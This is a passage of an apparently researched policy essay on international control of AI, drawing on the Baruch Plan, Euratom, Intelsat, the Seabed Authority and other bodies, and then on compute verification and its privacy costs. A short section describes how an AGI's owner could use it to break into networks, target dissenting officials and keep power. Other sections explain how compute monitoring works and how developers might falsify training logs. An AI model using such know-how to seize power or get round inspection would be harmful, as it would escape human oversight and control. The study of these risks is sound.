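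According to Atomic Archive's text of the chapter on its functions, the Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would own the refineries, the stockpiles, the separation plants and the reactors that make plutonium. It would also study atomic explosives, to be the first to learn of any new way to make a bomb. Countries and companies could run small research reactors under licence, make radioactive isotopes for industry and eventually build power stations. The Authority would treat fuel to make it hard to use in weapons, then lease it to them.

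The consultants were wary of creating too much central power. In the chapter on organisation, also at Atomic Archive, they wanted the Authority to take over only what security required. A UN body, perhaps the Security Council, would oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, so that no government could gain a lead over the others by seizing those on its own soil. It would have a token guard at most. For protection, the consultants relied on the year or more that a government would need, after seizing a plant, to make enough bombs to affect a war. Other countries could use that time to prepare.

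### Baruch's conditions and the Soviet refusal

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946 (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) set two conditions that the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept. The five permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto over the punishment of anyone who broke the agreement. The US would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after a control system was working and the members had set the punishments.

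The order of these steps was only partly Baruch's idea. In a covering letter to Barnard and colleagues' report, Acheson's committee had already pointed out that the US need not stop making bombs when the Authority opened, and had left the date for the US government to decide. The committee knew that the plan was risky for the US too. It estimated that disclosing the information needed just to discuss the plan could shorten a capable country's path to atomic weapons from five years to four.

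Under Baruch's terms, though, the Soviet Union would have had to hand its uranium mines to the Authority while the US still had the bomb, and then trust Washington to agree that the controls were adequate. Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and setting up controls afterwards.

*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, traces the Soviet position through Stalin's papers. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned Baruch's plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but by bodies within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Soviet delegates also objected to the Authority itself. According to a record of the debate in the National Library of New Zealand,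 they called it an international trust, meaning a business monopoly, that the US would dominate because it could always count on a voting majority.

On 31 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals for an international atomic authority by ten votes to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. If the same countries had run the Authority, they could have outvoted the Soviet Union whenever they liked. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. It was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

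Giving way on the veto might not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented it, Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have abandoned it. The US was sending its soldiers home from Europe while Soviet troops stayed, and it did not want to lose the bomb as well. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think the US government had given up hope by the middle of 1946. They also stress how far the idea got. For a few months, the only country with the bomb was officially proposing to hand its atomic industry to an international body, which few people would have predicted in 1944.

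### Euratom owned the plutonium on paper

Eleven years after Baruch's speech, six European countries did create an international owner of atomic material. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957. Under the treaty, plutonium and enriched uranium belong to the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom). A Supply Agency, which Euratom's Commission supervises, has first claim on material that the members produce. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, wherever the material comes from. Read literally, the treaty would let officials in Brussels decide which power station gets fuel.

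Other articles of the treaty remove most of this power. Anyone who properly holds the material has an unlimited right to use and consume it, so the Community cannot reclaim it from a power company that follows the rules. The Community owns only the material that its inspectors supervise, and they have no authority over material meant for defence. When France exploded its first atomic bomb in February 1960, the Community had no claim to the plutonium in it.

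The Agency's exclusive right to conclude contracts became largely a formality. Under rules adopted in 1960, power companies could negotiate with suppliers themselves and then submit the contract to the Agency. France bypassed even this step for some purchases and argued that the treaty's supply rules had lapsed in 1965. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 1971, but companies kept choosing their own suppliers. The founders had expected uranium to be scarce, but it was plentiful, so nobody needed an agency to share it out.

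The Agency has occasionally used its power. In the 1990s it limited purchases of cheap uranium from the former Soviet Union, and the European courts upheld its policy when a German power company sued. But Euratom's inspectors have mattered more. In 1990 the Commission put a German fuel factory under outside administration for four months after it broke uranium accounting rules.

The American consultants expected nearly the reverse in 1946, when they argued that inspection would fail without ownership. Euratom had an easier task than their Authority would have had, because its members were friendly neighbours who accepted a common court.

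### Intelsat's monopoly and its American manager

Intelsat, the model for MacAskill's AGI project, came much closer to real control. The US had the money and technology to build a satellite network alone. According to Forethought, it wanted partners mainly to win influence in developing countries during the Cold War. It also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a network that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress authorised a private company, Comsat, and let the president appoint three of its fifteen directors. Under the interim agreements of 1964, Comsat held the American share, which was the largest, and managed the whole system from day to day.

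Members' votes depended on how much they were expected to use the network, which gave the US about 61 per cent. Forethought puts the figure at 60.1 per cent, but 61 fits the other terms better. New members could take at most 17 per cent of the votes, which would shrink the founders' shares in proportion. This would reduce a 61 per cent share to 50.6 per cent (0.83 × 61), just above the guaranteed American minimum of 50.5, whereas a 60.1 per cent share would fall below the minimum, to 49.9.

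On fourteen important matters, the US needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, so at least one European country had to agree. But if a dispute over a budget, contract or launch lasted more than 60 days, the US needed only another 8.5 per cent and could go ahead without the Europeans. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

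European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised they lacked the technology. The American monopoly on launching satellites made catching up harder. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany built a communications satellite called Symphonie and had to ask the US to launch it. The US agreed on condition that they did not use it to compete commercially with Intelsat. This strengthened the French case for a European rocket, and the first Ariane flew in December 1979.

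In 1964, in return for a quick agreement on favourable terms, the US promised to negotiate permanent arrangements for Intelsat later. These took effect in 1973 and ended the US majority by capping the American vote at 40 per cent. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, and transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat itself by 1979.

Competition then eroded Intelsat's monopoly. Countries launched regional satellites in the 1980s, and fibre-optic cables took over much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. The US had lost interest in protecting Intelsat even before the Cold War ended. President Reagan approved private competitors in 1984, and a law passed in 2000 threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in America unless it became a private company. Its members privatised it in July 2001.

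MacAskill and Hadshar count Intelsat as a success. It covered the globe within five years, and both the US and its allies gained from it. Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant state will share a technology when it has reasons to want partners. It is weaker evidence that the partners could restrain that state, because the US gave up control after it had made the early decisions it cared about most, such as which type of satellite to use.

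### Industrial states rewrote the seabed treaty

Lumps of manganese that also contain nickel, copper and cobalt cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, proposed that countries treat the seabed beyond national waters as a common heritage. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted this principle in 1982. It made the minerals the property of mankind as a whole and set up an International Seabed Authority to act on mankind's behalf. The Authority would license miners and have its own mining company, the Enterprise.

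To give the Enterprise good sites, the drafters required any company that wanted to mine to propose an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The Authority would choose which half to keep, so the company had no reason to put all the best deposits in one half. The company would also have to sell the Enterprise its mining technology on commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy it elsewhere. Member governments would finance the Enterprise's first mine through loans and guarantees. Some years after mining began, three quarters of the members could amend the system and bind the rest.

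The Reagan administration disliked nearly all of this, including the possibility that amendments would bind the US without the Senate's consent. When 130 countries voted for the Convention in 1982, the US voted against it. Britain and West Germany abstained and did not sign. In 1984 these three and five other industrial countries agreed not to license mines on the same sites as one another, which gave their companies a small system to rival the Convention's.

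The Authority could not mine without these countries' money and machinery, and by 1990 metal prices were too low to make mining urgent. Developing countries therefore accepted a second agreement in July 1994, a few months before the Convention came into force. The agreement cancelled the compulsory sale of technology, the finance for the first mine and the special procedure for binding amendments. The Authority's secretariat would do the Enterprise's work until the Enterprise was ready to operate, and its first operations would have to be joint ventures.

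The 1994 agreement also changed the voting rules of the Authority's 36-member council. An important decision that lacks consensus needs two thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one group of members can now block it. One group consists of four large consumers of minerals, so three countries can block a decision that the other 33 support. If the US joined, it would have a guaranteed seat in this group.

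Most industrial countries joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea after 1994, but the US stayed out. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 American law. By then the Enterprise, the mining arm of the International Seabed Authority, had never mined anything, and nobody had begun commercial seabed mining in international waters.

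### Why none of these bodies became a tyranny

| Resource | What the body was to own | Who was to govern it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Uranium, thorium and all dangerous plants | A UN authority, with no veto over punishment | The Soviet Union refused, and the US kept its bombs |
| Atomic energy, Euratom, 1957 | Civil plutonium and enriched uranium | A Supply Agency under Euratom's Commission | Users kept practical control |
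| Satellites, Intelsat, 1964 | The global satellite network | Member states, with a US majority at first | The US dominated it, then lost its majority; members privatised it in 2001 |
| Seabed minerals, 1982 | Minerals held for mankind, and a mining company | An assembly of all members and a council of 36 | Industrial states stayed out until a new agreement weakened it |

Strong states rejected the Atomic Development Authority, dominated Intelsat, and kept Euratom and the Seabed Authority from using much of the power that ownership seemed to give them. Supporters of a joint AI project therefore have good reason to expect powerful governments to resist real international ownership. The record provides very little evidence about how a body would behave once it had such ownership. Nobody used any of these bodies to tyrannise the world, but only Intelsat controlled its resource in practice, and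 its near-monopoly lasted little more than a decade.

Intelsat could not have coerced its members for long, because they had their own armies and the ground stations stood on their territory. If a rogue director had cut off a country's satellite calls, the country would have been inconvenienced and would have laid more cables. Even the proposed Atomic Development Authority, which would have handled material for bombs, was not meant to have a force that could hold a plant against the host country.

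### How AI could break the pattern

Plutonium can destroy a city, but anyone who wanted to rule with it would have needed thousands of engineers, soldiers and clerks, who could have refused to help. AGI could do much of that work itself. To hold on to power, its owner could use it to break into the members' computer networks, identify officials likely to vote against the project, write propaganda and design the next, more capable system. As AI replaced more of the staff, fewer people would be in a position to stop the owner.

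Baruch wanted his Authority to have a modest advantage of this sort. He said it should lead the world in atomic science and so add to its legal powers "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". In 1946 such a lead would have helped the Authority catch cheats, but would have given it only limited power beyond that. As Zaidi and Dafoe point out, extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can survive an attack and strike back, whereas AI's strategic value has no obvious plateau. A country that trailed the owner of the best AI might therefore never have enough to feel safe, even though it could deter the leading nuclear power with a smaller arsenal.

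AI would also remove the delay of a year or more that the American consultants relied on. Someone who seized a data centre containing a trained model and had the keys to run it could start using it the same day.

Spreading the data centres among the members would help only if each member had a copy of the model and people who could run it without the project's central staff. The members could then respond to a seizure with equal capabilities. But more copies would create more opportunities for theft, and a single careless or hostile member could remove the model's safety limits.

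These dangers depend on how far ahead the international body's AI is. If several companies had models about as good, the body would have competitors ready to replace it, much as Intelsat did in the 1990s. Even a far superior system would need chips, electricity and repairs, and the countries hosting it could cut off its power supply if they noticed the abuse in time. That would be harder if their hospitals, banks and armies had come to depend on the system.

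The founders might also fail to take the problem seriously if they sign the treaty while AI is still weak, when a monopoly over it seems no more dangerous than one over telephone satellites. Intelsat's members were able to change an agreement that favoured the US after nine years, and the US could not use the satellites to resist them. The members of an AGI project might find that the system they jointly owned had become the main obstacle to changing the terms.

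## Would its mandate grow?

An international body can become powerful by taking on new tasks, even if it owns nothing. Sinclair (2015) writes in *State Formation, Liberal Reform, and the Growth of International Organizations* that such bodies have expanded their legal powers both formally and informally. Usually only formal expansion requires an amendment that governments must accept.

Expanding the mandate can be sensible, because an authority with a fixed list of tasks could do nothing if AI became dangerous in a way that its founders had not foreseen. But a series of sensible expansions could produce a body that none of its members would have agreed to create.

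### Why mandates grow

Founding documents rely on broad words such as "security", "development" and "safety", and somebody has to decide what they cover. Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* that an organisation's staff often decide this, because they have expert knowledge and appear to be applying neutral rules. "Security" once meant safety from foreign armies and was a matter for soldiers. After the Cold War, officials at several organisations argued that poverty, pollution and abusive governments also threatened people's security. This gave them grounds to intervene in many more places, mostly poor countries.

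One task can also lead to another. Barnett and Finnemore describe how the UN and the European Union trained police forces abroad. Professional police need working courts and prisons, courts need trained lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. Police training therefore grew into reform of a country's whole legal system.

The political scientist Ernst Haas called this kind of pressure "spillover" when he studied the European Coal and Steel Community in the 1950s. Niemann and Schmitter (2009) explain in *Neofunctionalism* that joint control of coal and steel would not have worked well unless governments also coordinated transport, because raw materials had to cross borders. Haas expected companies and trade unions to see benefits in European institutions and press for more. He predicted a European political community within about twelve years.

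European integration did not advance as Haas's theory of spillover predicted. In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, began a boycott that paralysed the European Community until the following year, and in the mid-1970s Haas called the theory "obsolete". Integration then revived in the 1980s. Spillover seems to be a real pressure, but a determined government can resist it for years.

The theory may also be weaker outside Europe. Niemann and Schmitter think it presumes democracies with fairly advanced economies, so it would be a poor fit for an authority run by the US and China. In *Beyond the nation state* (1964), Haas studied a worldwide body, the International Labour Organization (ILO). According to Ruggie (2008), Haas concluded that the ILO had developed a meaningful body of labour law. But the ILO still cannot make a country ratify its conventions.

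Crises speed up the growth of a mandate, because governments want to act quickly and an existing organisation is ready to use. Rivals and criminals add to the pressure for a wider mandate by moving to activities the rules don't cover. Some governments also want an outside body to demand what their own parliaments would refuse.

### The Security Council as a lawmaker

Before 2001, the UN Security Council mostly used its binding powers against particular threats, such as an invasion or a civil war. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted resolution 1373, which the US had drafted. The resolution, which had no end date, required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' money and report within 90 days on what it had done. Many of these duties came from a 1999 treaty that only four countries had ratified, so the Council's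 fifteen members bound every UN member to rules that almost none had yet accepted.

The resolution did not define terrorism. Governments could apply the new laws to armed groups or to peaceful critics, and some did both.

The Council legislated for everyone again in April 2004. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had recently confessed to passing on nuclear technology, and existing treaties dealt mainly with governments, not private smugglers. Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws that would keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. India and others were uneasy about fifteen countries making law for all. The Council gave the committee overseeing the resolution a two-year term, which it has repeatedly extended, most recently to November 2032.

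The Council's orders to governments on terrorism started with bank accounts in 2001. By December 2017 the main worry was fighters returning from Syria and Iraq, and the Council ordered governments to collect airline passengers' records and to build systems for identifying terrorists by fingerprints, faces or other biometric data.

A similar Security Council resolution on AI could bind countries that had refused to join any AI treaty. It would pass with nine votes and no veto, which might happen after an AI disaster. Enforcing it would be harder. The Council has relied mainly on reports, visits and advice to get countries to pass the laws that resolutions 1373 and 1540 require.

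### The conditions on IMF loans

The US led the Security Council's turn to legislation, but the growth of IMF loan conditions had several causes. In its early decades the Fund mainly asked borrowers to limit budget deficits and bank credit. Devesh Kapur and Richard Webb counted about 6 conditions in a typical programme in the 1970s, 10 in the 1980s and 26 in the late 1990s. Many of the later conditions concerned the structure of the borrower's economy. By Morris Goldstein's count, Indonesia's programme reached about 140 structural conditions in 1998, including one to end a clove monopoly controlled by President Suharto's son.

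Large shareholders wanted some of these conditions and the Fund's staff wanted others. Borrowing governments sometimes wanted conditions too. James Vreeland found that Uruguay signed an IMF agreement in 1990 although it had plenty of foreign currency. Its president wanted economic reforms that faced opposition at home, and the agreement gave his opponents more to lose by blocking them.

The IMF expanded its work without a new charter. In *The Scope Expansion of International Organizations* (Liu, 2026), a former senior IMF official says that the mandate stayed the same while ideas of what was "macro-critical", or important to the whole economy, kept changing. Almost everything in an economy can affect the whole of it, so, as an Australian Treasury paper quoted by Liu puts it, "the challenge is knowing when to stop". Two former officials also admitted that the IMF's leaders look for other things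 to do in quiet times, when few countries need to borrow.

The Fund has tried to cut back its conditions, and in 2009 it abolished structural performance criteria, the strictest kind of structural condition. But Alexandros Kentikelenis, Thomas Stubbs and Lawrence King coded 55,465 conditions from 1985 to 2014 and found that the number rose again after 2008. All these counts treat trivial and drastic conditions alike, so they measure the breadth of the Fund's demands better than their severity.

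### From drug money to charities

The Financial Action Task Force has no founding treaty and cannot legally bind anyone. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to stop drug traffickers from laundering money through banks. It extended its recommendations to other serious crimes in 1996, to terrorism in October 2001 and to the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012. Because criminals can avoid banks, it also added rules on cash couriers in 2004 and on cryptocurrency businesses in 2019. Its mandate used to expire every few years unless members renewed it, but in 2019 they made it open-ended.

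About 40 members write the recommendations, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. The Task Force pressures them to comply mainly by publishing a list of those with weak controls, known as the grey list. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the IMF estimated in 2021 that a listing cuts a country's capital inflows by about 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Charities suffered when the Task Force extended its work to terrorist financing. In a 2001 rule, it declared them "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists. Banks became wary of charities that sent money to war zones, and in a 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of American charities working abroad reported trouble with their banks. The rule also gave governments an acceptable justification for controlling independent groups. Ben Hayes reported in 2012 that only five of the 159 countries assessed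 had received the top rating for compliance with it. They included Egypt and Tunisia, which were assessed under Hosni Mubarak and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali respectively.

In 2016, after the rule had been in place for fifteen years, the Task Force dropped the phrase and told governments to focus on the charities most at risk.

The officials behind this growth came mostly from the finance ministries of rich countries, and they did not need inspectors or a court. An AI body that only set standards could gain similar power if it published a list of unsafe countries and its members then refused to sell chips to those countries.

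### Nuclear inspectors had to ask

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly at a site the IAEA visited regularly. The agency had concentrated on the material Iraq declared. Its agreements also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had not used those inspections to search for hidden facilities.

The agency's staff proposed stronger methods. In 1995 the governing board endorsed those that existing agreements already allowed, and in May 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol to authorize the rest. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, the factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can request access at 24 hours' notice and take samples that may reveal traces of undeclared work.

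Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. More than 140 have, but Brazil, which enriches uranium, has long refused. Iran applied it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

Of the four bodies, the IAEA gives the least reason to fear mandate expansion. Its members responded openly to a known failure, and no country had to accept the resulting protocol. But a government with something to hide can also refuse it. For AI, the protocol is a precedent for extending inspection from equipment to research, since it covers some laboratories that hold no uranium.

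### How an AI mandate could spread

A new AI authority would probably begin with large training runs, because inspectors can find the thousands of chips they need. A limit on training would not cover existing models, and developers can improve a model's answers after training by giving it more computing time. To check a training run, an inspector mainly needs to know how many chips ran and for how long, but checking how people use a model may require knowing what they asked it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to halt training before controls on use become necessary.

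The authority's mandate could also spread from large computers to small ones. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments exclude small-scale computing from any controls on compute, but warns that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. If a terrorist used such a model to design a toxin, governments would find it hard to defend the exemption.

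The same problem leads from controlling hardware to controlling published research. If a new method let ten chips do the work of a thousand, counting chips would reveal little, and inspectors would want to know about the method before others used it. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers research from the start, and they expect the restrictions may eventually have to include kinds of AI quite different from today's.

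An authority founded to prevent catastrophes could end up regulating speech. The Security Council acted against terrorist financing in 2001, and in 2005 it called on states to prohibit incitement to terrorism. An AI authority that tested models for help with biological weapons could also test them for propaganda, using much of the same staff and equipment. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require services to uphold "core socialist values", so at least one likely member might welcome such testing.

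The mandate could also expand into economic policy. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power, among other problems, before lifting the halt on AI development. A body founded to prevent human extinction could then keep operating because governments disagreed about unemployment.

Members would find it easier to keep speech and economic policy out of the authority's mandate than to keep out small computers, research or the use of existing models. A government can refuse to police propaganda without weakening the defence against dangerous AI, but ignoring any of those last three could defeat the authority's original purpose.

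### The arithmetic of a falling threshold

Suppose an authority forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the upper limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. They cite a historical estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, the authority would have to divide its limit by three every year to keep the same capability out of reach. After five years the limit would be 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

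Some estimates are higher. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. The rate could rise further if AI systems did much of the research, so the table also includes a tenfold rate as an illustration. The figures in brackets show how many H100 chips would reach the limit in a month.

| Time since founding | Threefold gain a year | Fourfold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year |
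|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁴ (1,000) | 10²⁴ (1,000) | 10²⁴ (1,000) |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²³ (330) | 2.5 × 10²³ (250) | 10²³ (100) |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²² (37) | 1.6 × 10²² (16) | 10²¹ (1) |
| 5 years | 4.1 × 10²¹ (4) | 9.8 × 10²⁰ (1) | 10¹⁹ (1 chip for about 7 hours) |

Even at the threefold rate, the ban on training would extend down to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. The draft now lets people train models below that size without asking permission. The threshold for registering clusters would also fall, from 16 H100 chips to one in about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues accept that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, but they doubt that anyone could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try.

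The calculation may exaggerate the fall for small machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that many past gains were much larger for big training runs than for small ones. If so, the threshold would fall more slowly as it approached the size of a home computer. An authority could also keep the limit unchanged if the world had adapted to a capability, for example by repairing the software flaws that an AI could exploit.

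Supporters of a halt have a more direct reply, which is to slow the research. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.2-fold, the limit after five years would be about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, and a forbidden run would still need about 400 chips for a month. Restrictions on making better chips would also help, because a secret project would have to hide more machines. Scher and colleagues also considered the harsher plan of scrapping existing AI chips and the industry that makes them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would lose much of the AI they already use.

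Critics can answer that limits on research are an expansion of the mandate, because an agency that began by counting chips would then decide which ideas people may study and publish. The MIRI draft includes this power from the start, so parliaments would at least know what they were ratifying. If an agency instead sought the power later, after its compute limit had begun to fail, governments would find it hardest to refuse.

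The research limits would also have to work very well. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. If somebody published a comparable idea, the authority could not undo the publication, and it would have to lower its threshold or accept a weaker ban.

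### Bodies that stayed narrow or lost powers

The Security Council and the Financial Action Task Force attract attention because they grew. Other organisations changed much less. The OPCW's lists of controlled chemicals stayed the same from 1997 until 2019, when members added the Novichok nerve agents after an attack in England. But it gained one large new task in 2018, when a majority voted to let it identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria.

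Governments have also refused to let international bodies expand their mandates. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, Russia, China and others tried to bring parts of the internet under the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telephone and radio networks. They dropped their boldest proposals, but 55 of the 144 countries entitled to sign the resulting treaty still did not sign it at the conference. At the World Trade Organization, the US complained that appeal judges were exceeding their mandate and blocked new appointments. Since December 2019, there have been too few judges to hear an appeal.

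Liu tests this more broadly, using 630,500 job advertisements from 234 international organisations between 2007 and 2024. If a labour organisation starts hiring climate experts, its work has probably changed, even if its charter has not. Only about 60 per cent of the IAEA's advertised work concerned energy. Much of the rest was in fields such as health and farming, where the agency promotes uses of nuclear science. A body can therefore work in many fields without gaining power over anyone.

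Liu used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to study what causes mandates to grow. Organisations outside AI and telecommunications moved into the field if their largest member economy had begun to talk more about AI at the UN, but generally not otherwise. Growth could also reverse, as when organisations dominated by the US paid less attention to climate change after Donald Trump won the 2016 election.

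Liu estimates the move into AI and telecommunications at 23.7 percentage points of an organisation's focus. That seems very large, since AI alone made up well under 1 per cent of the work advertised across all the organisations. The direction of the result is therefore more credible than its size. The study is also a working paper, and job advertisements show what staff do, which may differ from what they can force others to do.

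If Liu is right, mandate expansion depends heavily on the strongest member, because officials look for new work where that member's money and attention are. The US has complained about "mission creep" at the IMF under both Joe Biden and Trump, and Trump's government rejects global control of AI. A new UN body for AI would probably stay small while the US holds that position. One that both the US and China wanted to strengthen would face much less resistance.

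A compute limit weakens if nobody amends it, whereas air safety rules left unchanged for five years keep working. If members blocked every change to the 10²⁴ FLOP limit that Scher and colleagues chose, while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a legal training run five years later could achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. That is about 240 times the limit and more than twice the threshold in the revoked US executive order.

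## Would checking AI chips become global surveillance?

A limit on training compute has little effect unless somebody can check how people use their chips. This checking, called compute verification, would monitor machines that people use to write, do research and treat patients, so its records can also reveal what somebody asked or said. Sastry and colleagues list threats to personal privacy among the main risks of governing AI through its hardware.

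### What each method would reveal

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight detailed treaty proposals and found a registry in seven. Inspectors would learn how much computing power each country and company had, but not what they used it for. Governments could also use the registry to enforce export bans, and an enemy could use it to choose bombing targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges the bombing risk but points out that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.

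A registry goes out of date when owners move or smuggle chips, so some proposals would also check where chips are by timing their replies to messages. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, and replies to other servers narrow the area further. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check shows roughly which country a chip is in, which reveals little about a hospital but could show that an army had moved its computers abroad.

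Power monitoring shows what kind of work chips are doing. During training, chips alternate between heavy calculation and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) warns that the rhythm is harder to detect at the meter for a whole site, and that real agreements will rarely let inspectors attach sensors to individual chips.

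A sensitive probe could also help a spy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which magnetic signals from power cables revealed a model's structure, and Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that reconstructed users' text. But inspectors may not need such detailed recordings. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, and their software worked nearly as well with about 39,000. A treaty could require sensors that record less detail, which would give a spy less information.

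Network monitoring measures the data that chips exchange. Chips that train one large model together must exchange far more data than chips that answer separate questions, so just counting the traffic would reveal a good deal about what the chips are doing, and copying it could reveal nearly everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a cluster's traffic for later checking on equipment that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues warn that such devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They want both sides to vet the design and take apart a random sample.

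Logs would record what a cluster computes. In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, developers would declare their models, code and training data, as well as users' questions and the answers they get. They would use technology designed to keep all of this confidential. Without that protection, the log of a popular chatbot would show what people had asked about their illnesses or their government.

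Inspectors could test the logs by re-running samples of a training job. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector would start from one copy, repeat the training that followed and compare the result with the next copy. If a developer had lied about 2 per cent of these stretches of training, repeating 150 chosen at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one lie. The inspector would see only a fraction of the job, but would need a working copy of the model and some of its data, both of which a thief would also want.

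On-site inspectors need no new technology, and seven of the eight proposals include them. They can count chips and notice a locked room. But they also see staff, screens and neighbouring equipment, and some may report to an intelligence service, as some did in Iraq in the 1990s. Baker and colleagues also discuss interviews with staff, perhaps with improved lie detectors, which they admit a government could abuse.

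Remote switches reveal less than logs or inspectors, but they give whoever controls them more power. In one design Ansari describes, a chip periodically needs a new electronic licence and slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed when the old one expires. The issuer could therefore cripple a country's chips by not renewing their licences. Ansari considers the main objection political, because many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage. Several governments could share control of the licences, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

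### A hospital group's 500 chips

Suppose a hospital group owns 500 H100 chips. It uses them to analyse scans and type up doctors' notes by day, and to train new models on patients' records at night. The table shows what an inspector would learn under three kinds of monitoring with no special privacy protections.

| Monitoring | What the inspector learns | What else somebody could do with it |
|---|---|---|
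| Registry alone | The owner, the address, and the number and type of chips | Enforce an export ban, or plan a theft |
| Workload classification | When the chips train models, answer requests or do other work | Notice a surge in scans during an epidemic, or guess when a new model is coming |
| Full logging | The models, the training records, and every request and answer | Look up a politician's diagnosis, or steal the hospital's models |

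Only full logging exposes patients directly, but classification could lead to it. If software labelled the cluster's work once an hour and was wrong 3 per cent of the time, it would make about 22 mistakes a month, and some would make a permitted job look forbidden. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous signs by asking for an explanation, then investigating, and perhaps demanding more intrusive checks. So the hospital might have to open its logs because of a software error.

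Whether the hospital had to deal with inspectors would depend on the treaty's threshold. Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for thousands of chips used over several months, so it would not cover this cluster. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100 chips, so the hospital would have to keep its chips in a monitored facility. If the hospital used all 500 to train one model, the training run would pass the draft's lower limit of 10²² FLOP in about 14 hours, so the coalition's authorities would have to approve and monitor it.

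### Checking data without seeing it

Engineers hope to avoid most of this exposure with three techniques, which they can combine.

The first is a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The computer also mixes in a secret random number so that an outsider cannot guess the contents and test the guess. The hospital would hand over the string on the day it trained a model. If the hospital later had to produce the training data for a check, the string would prove that it had not swapped the file for a harmless one.

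That check could run on neutral hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre that the parties build and guard together. A developer would bring its real data in encrypted form, and the computers would compare it with the earlier commitment and run the inspectors' tests on it. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers, while the developer's side controls the room around them, blocks radio signals and searches people on the way out, so that only the result leaves the building.

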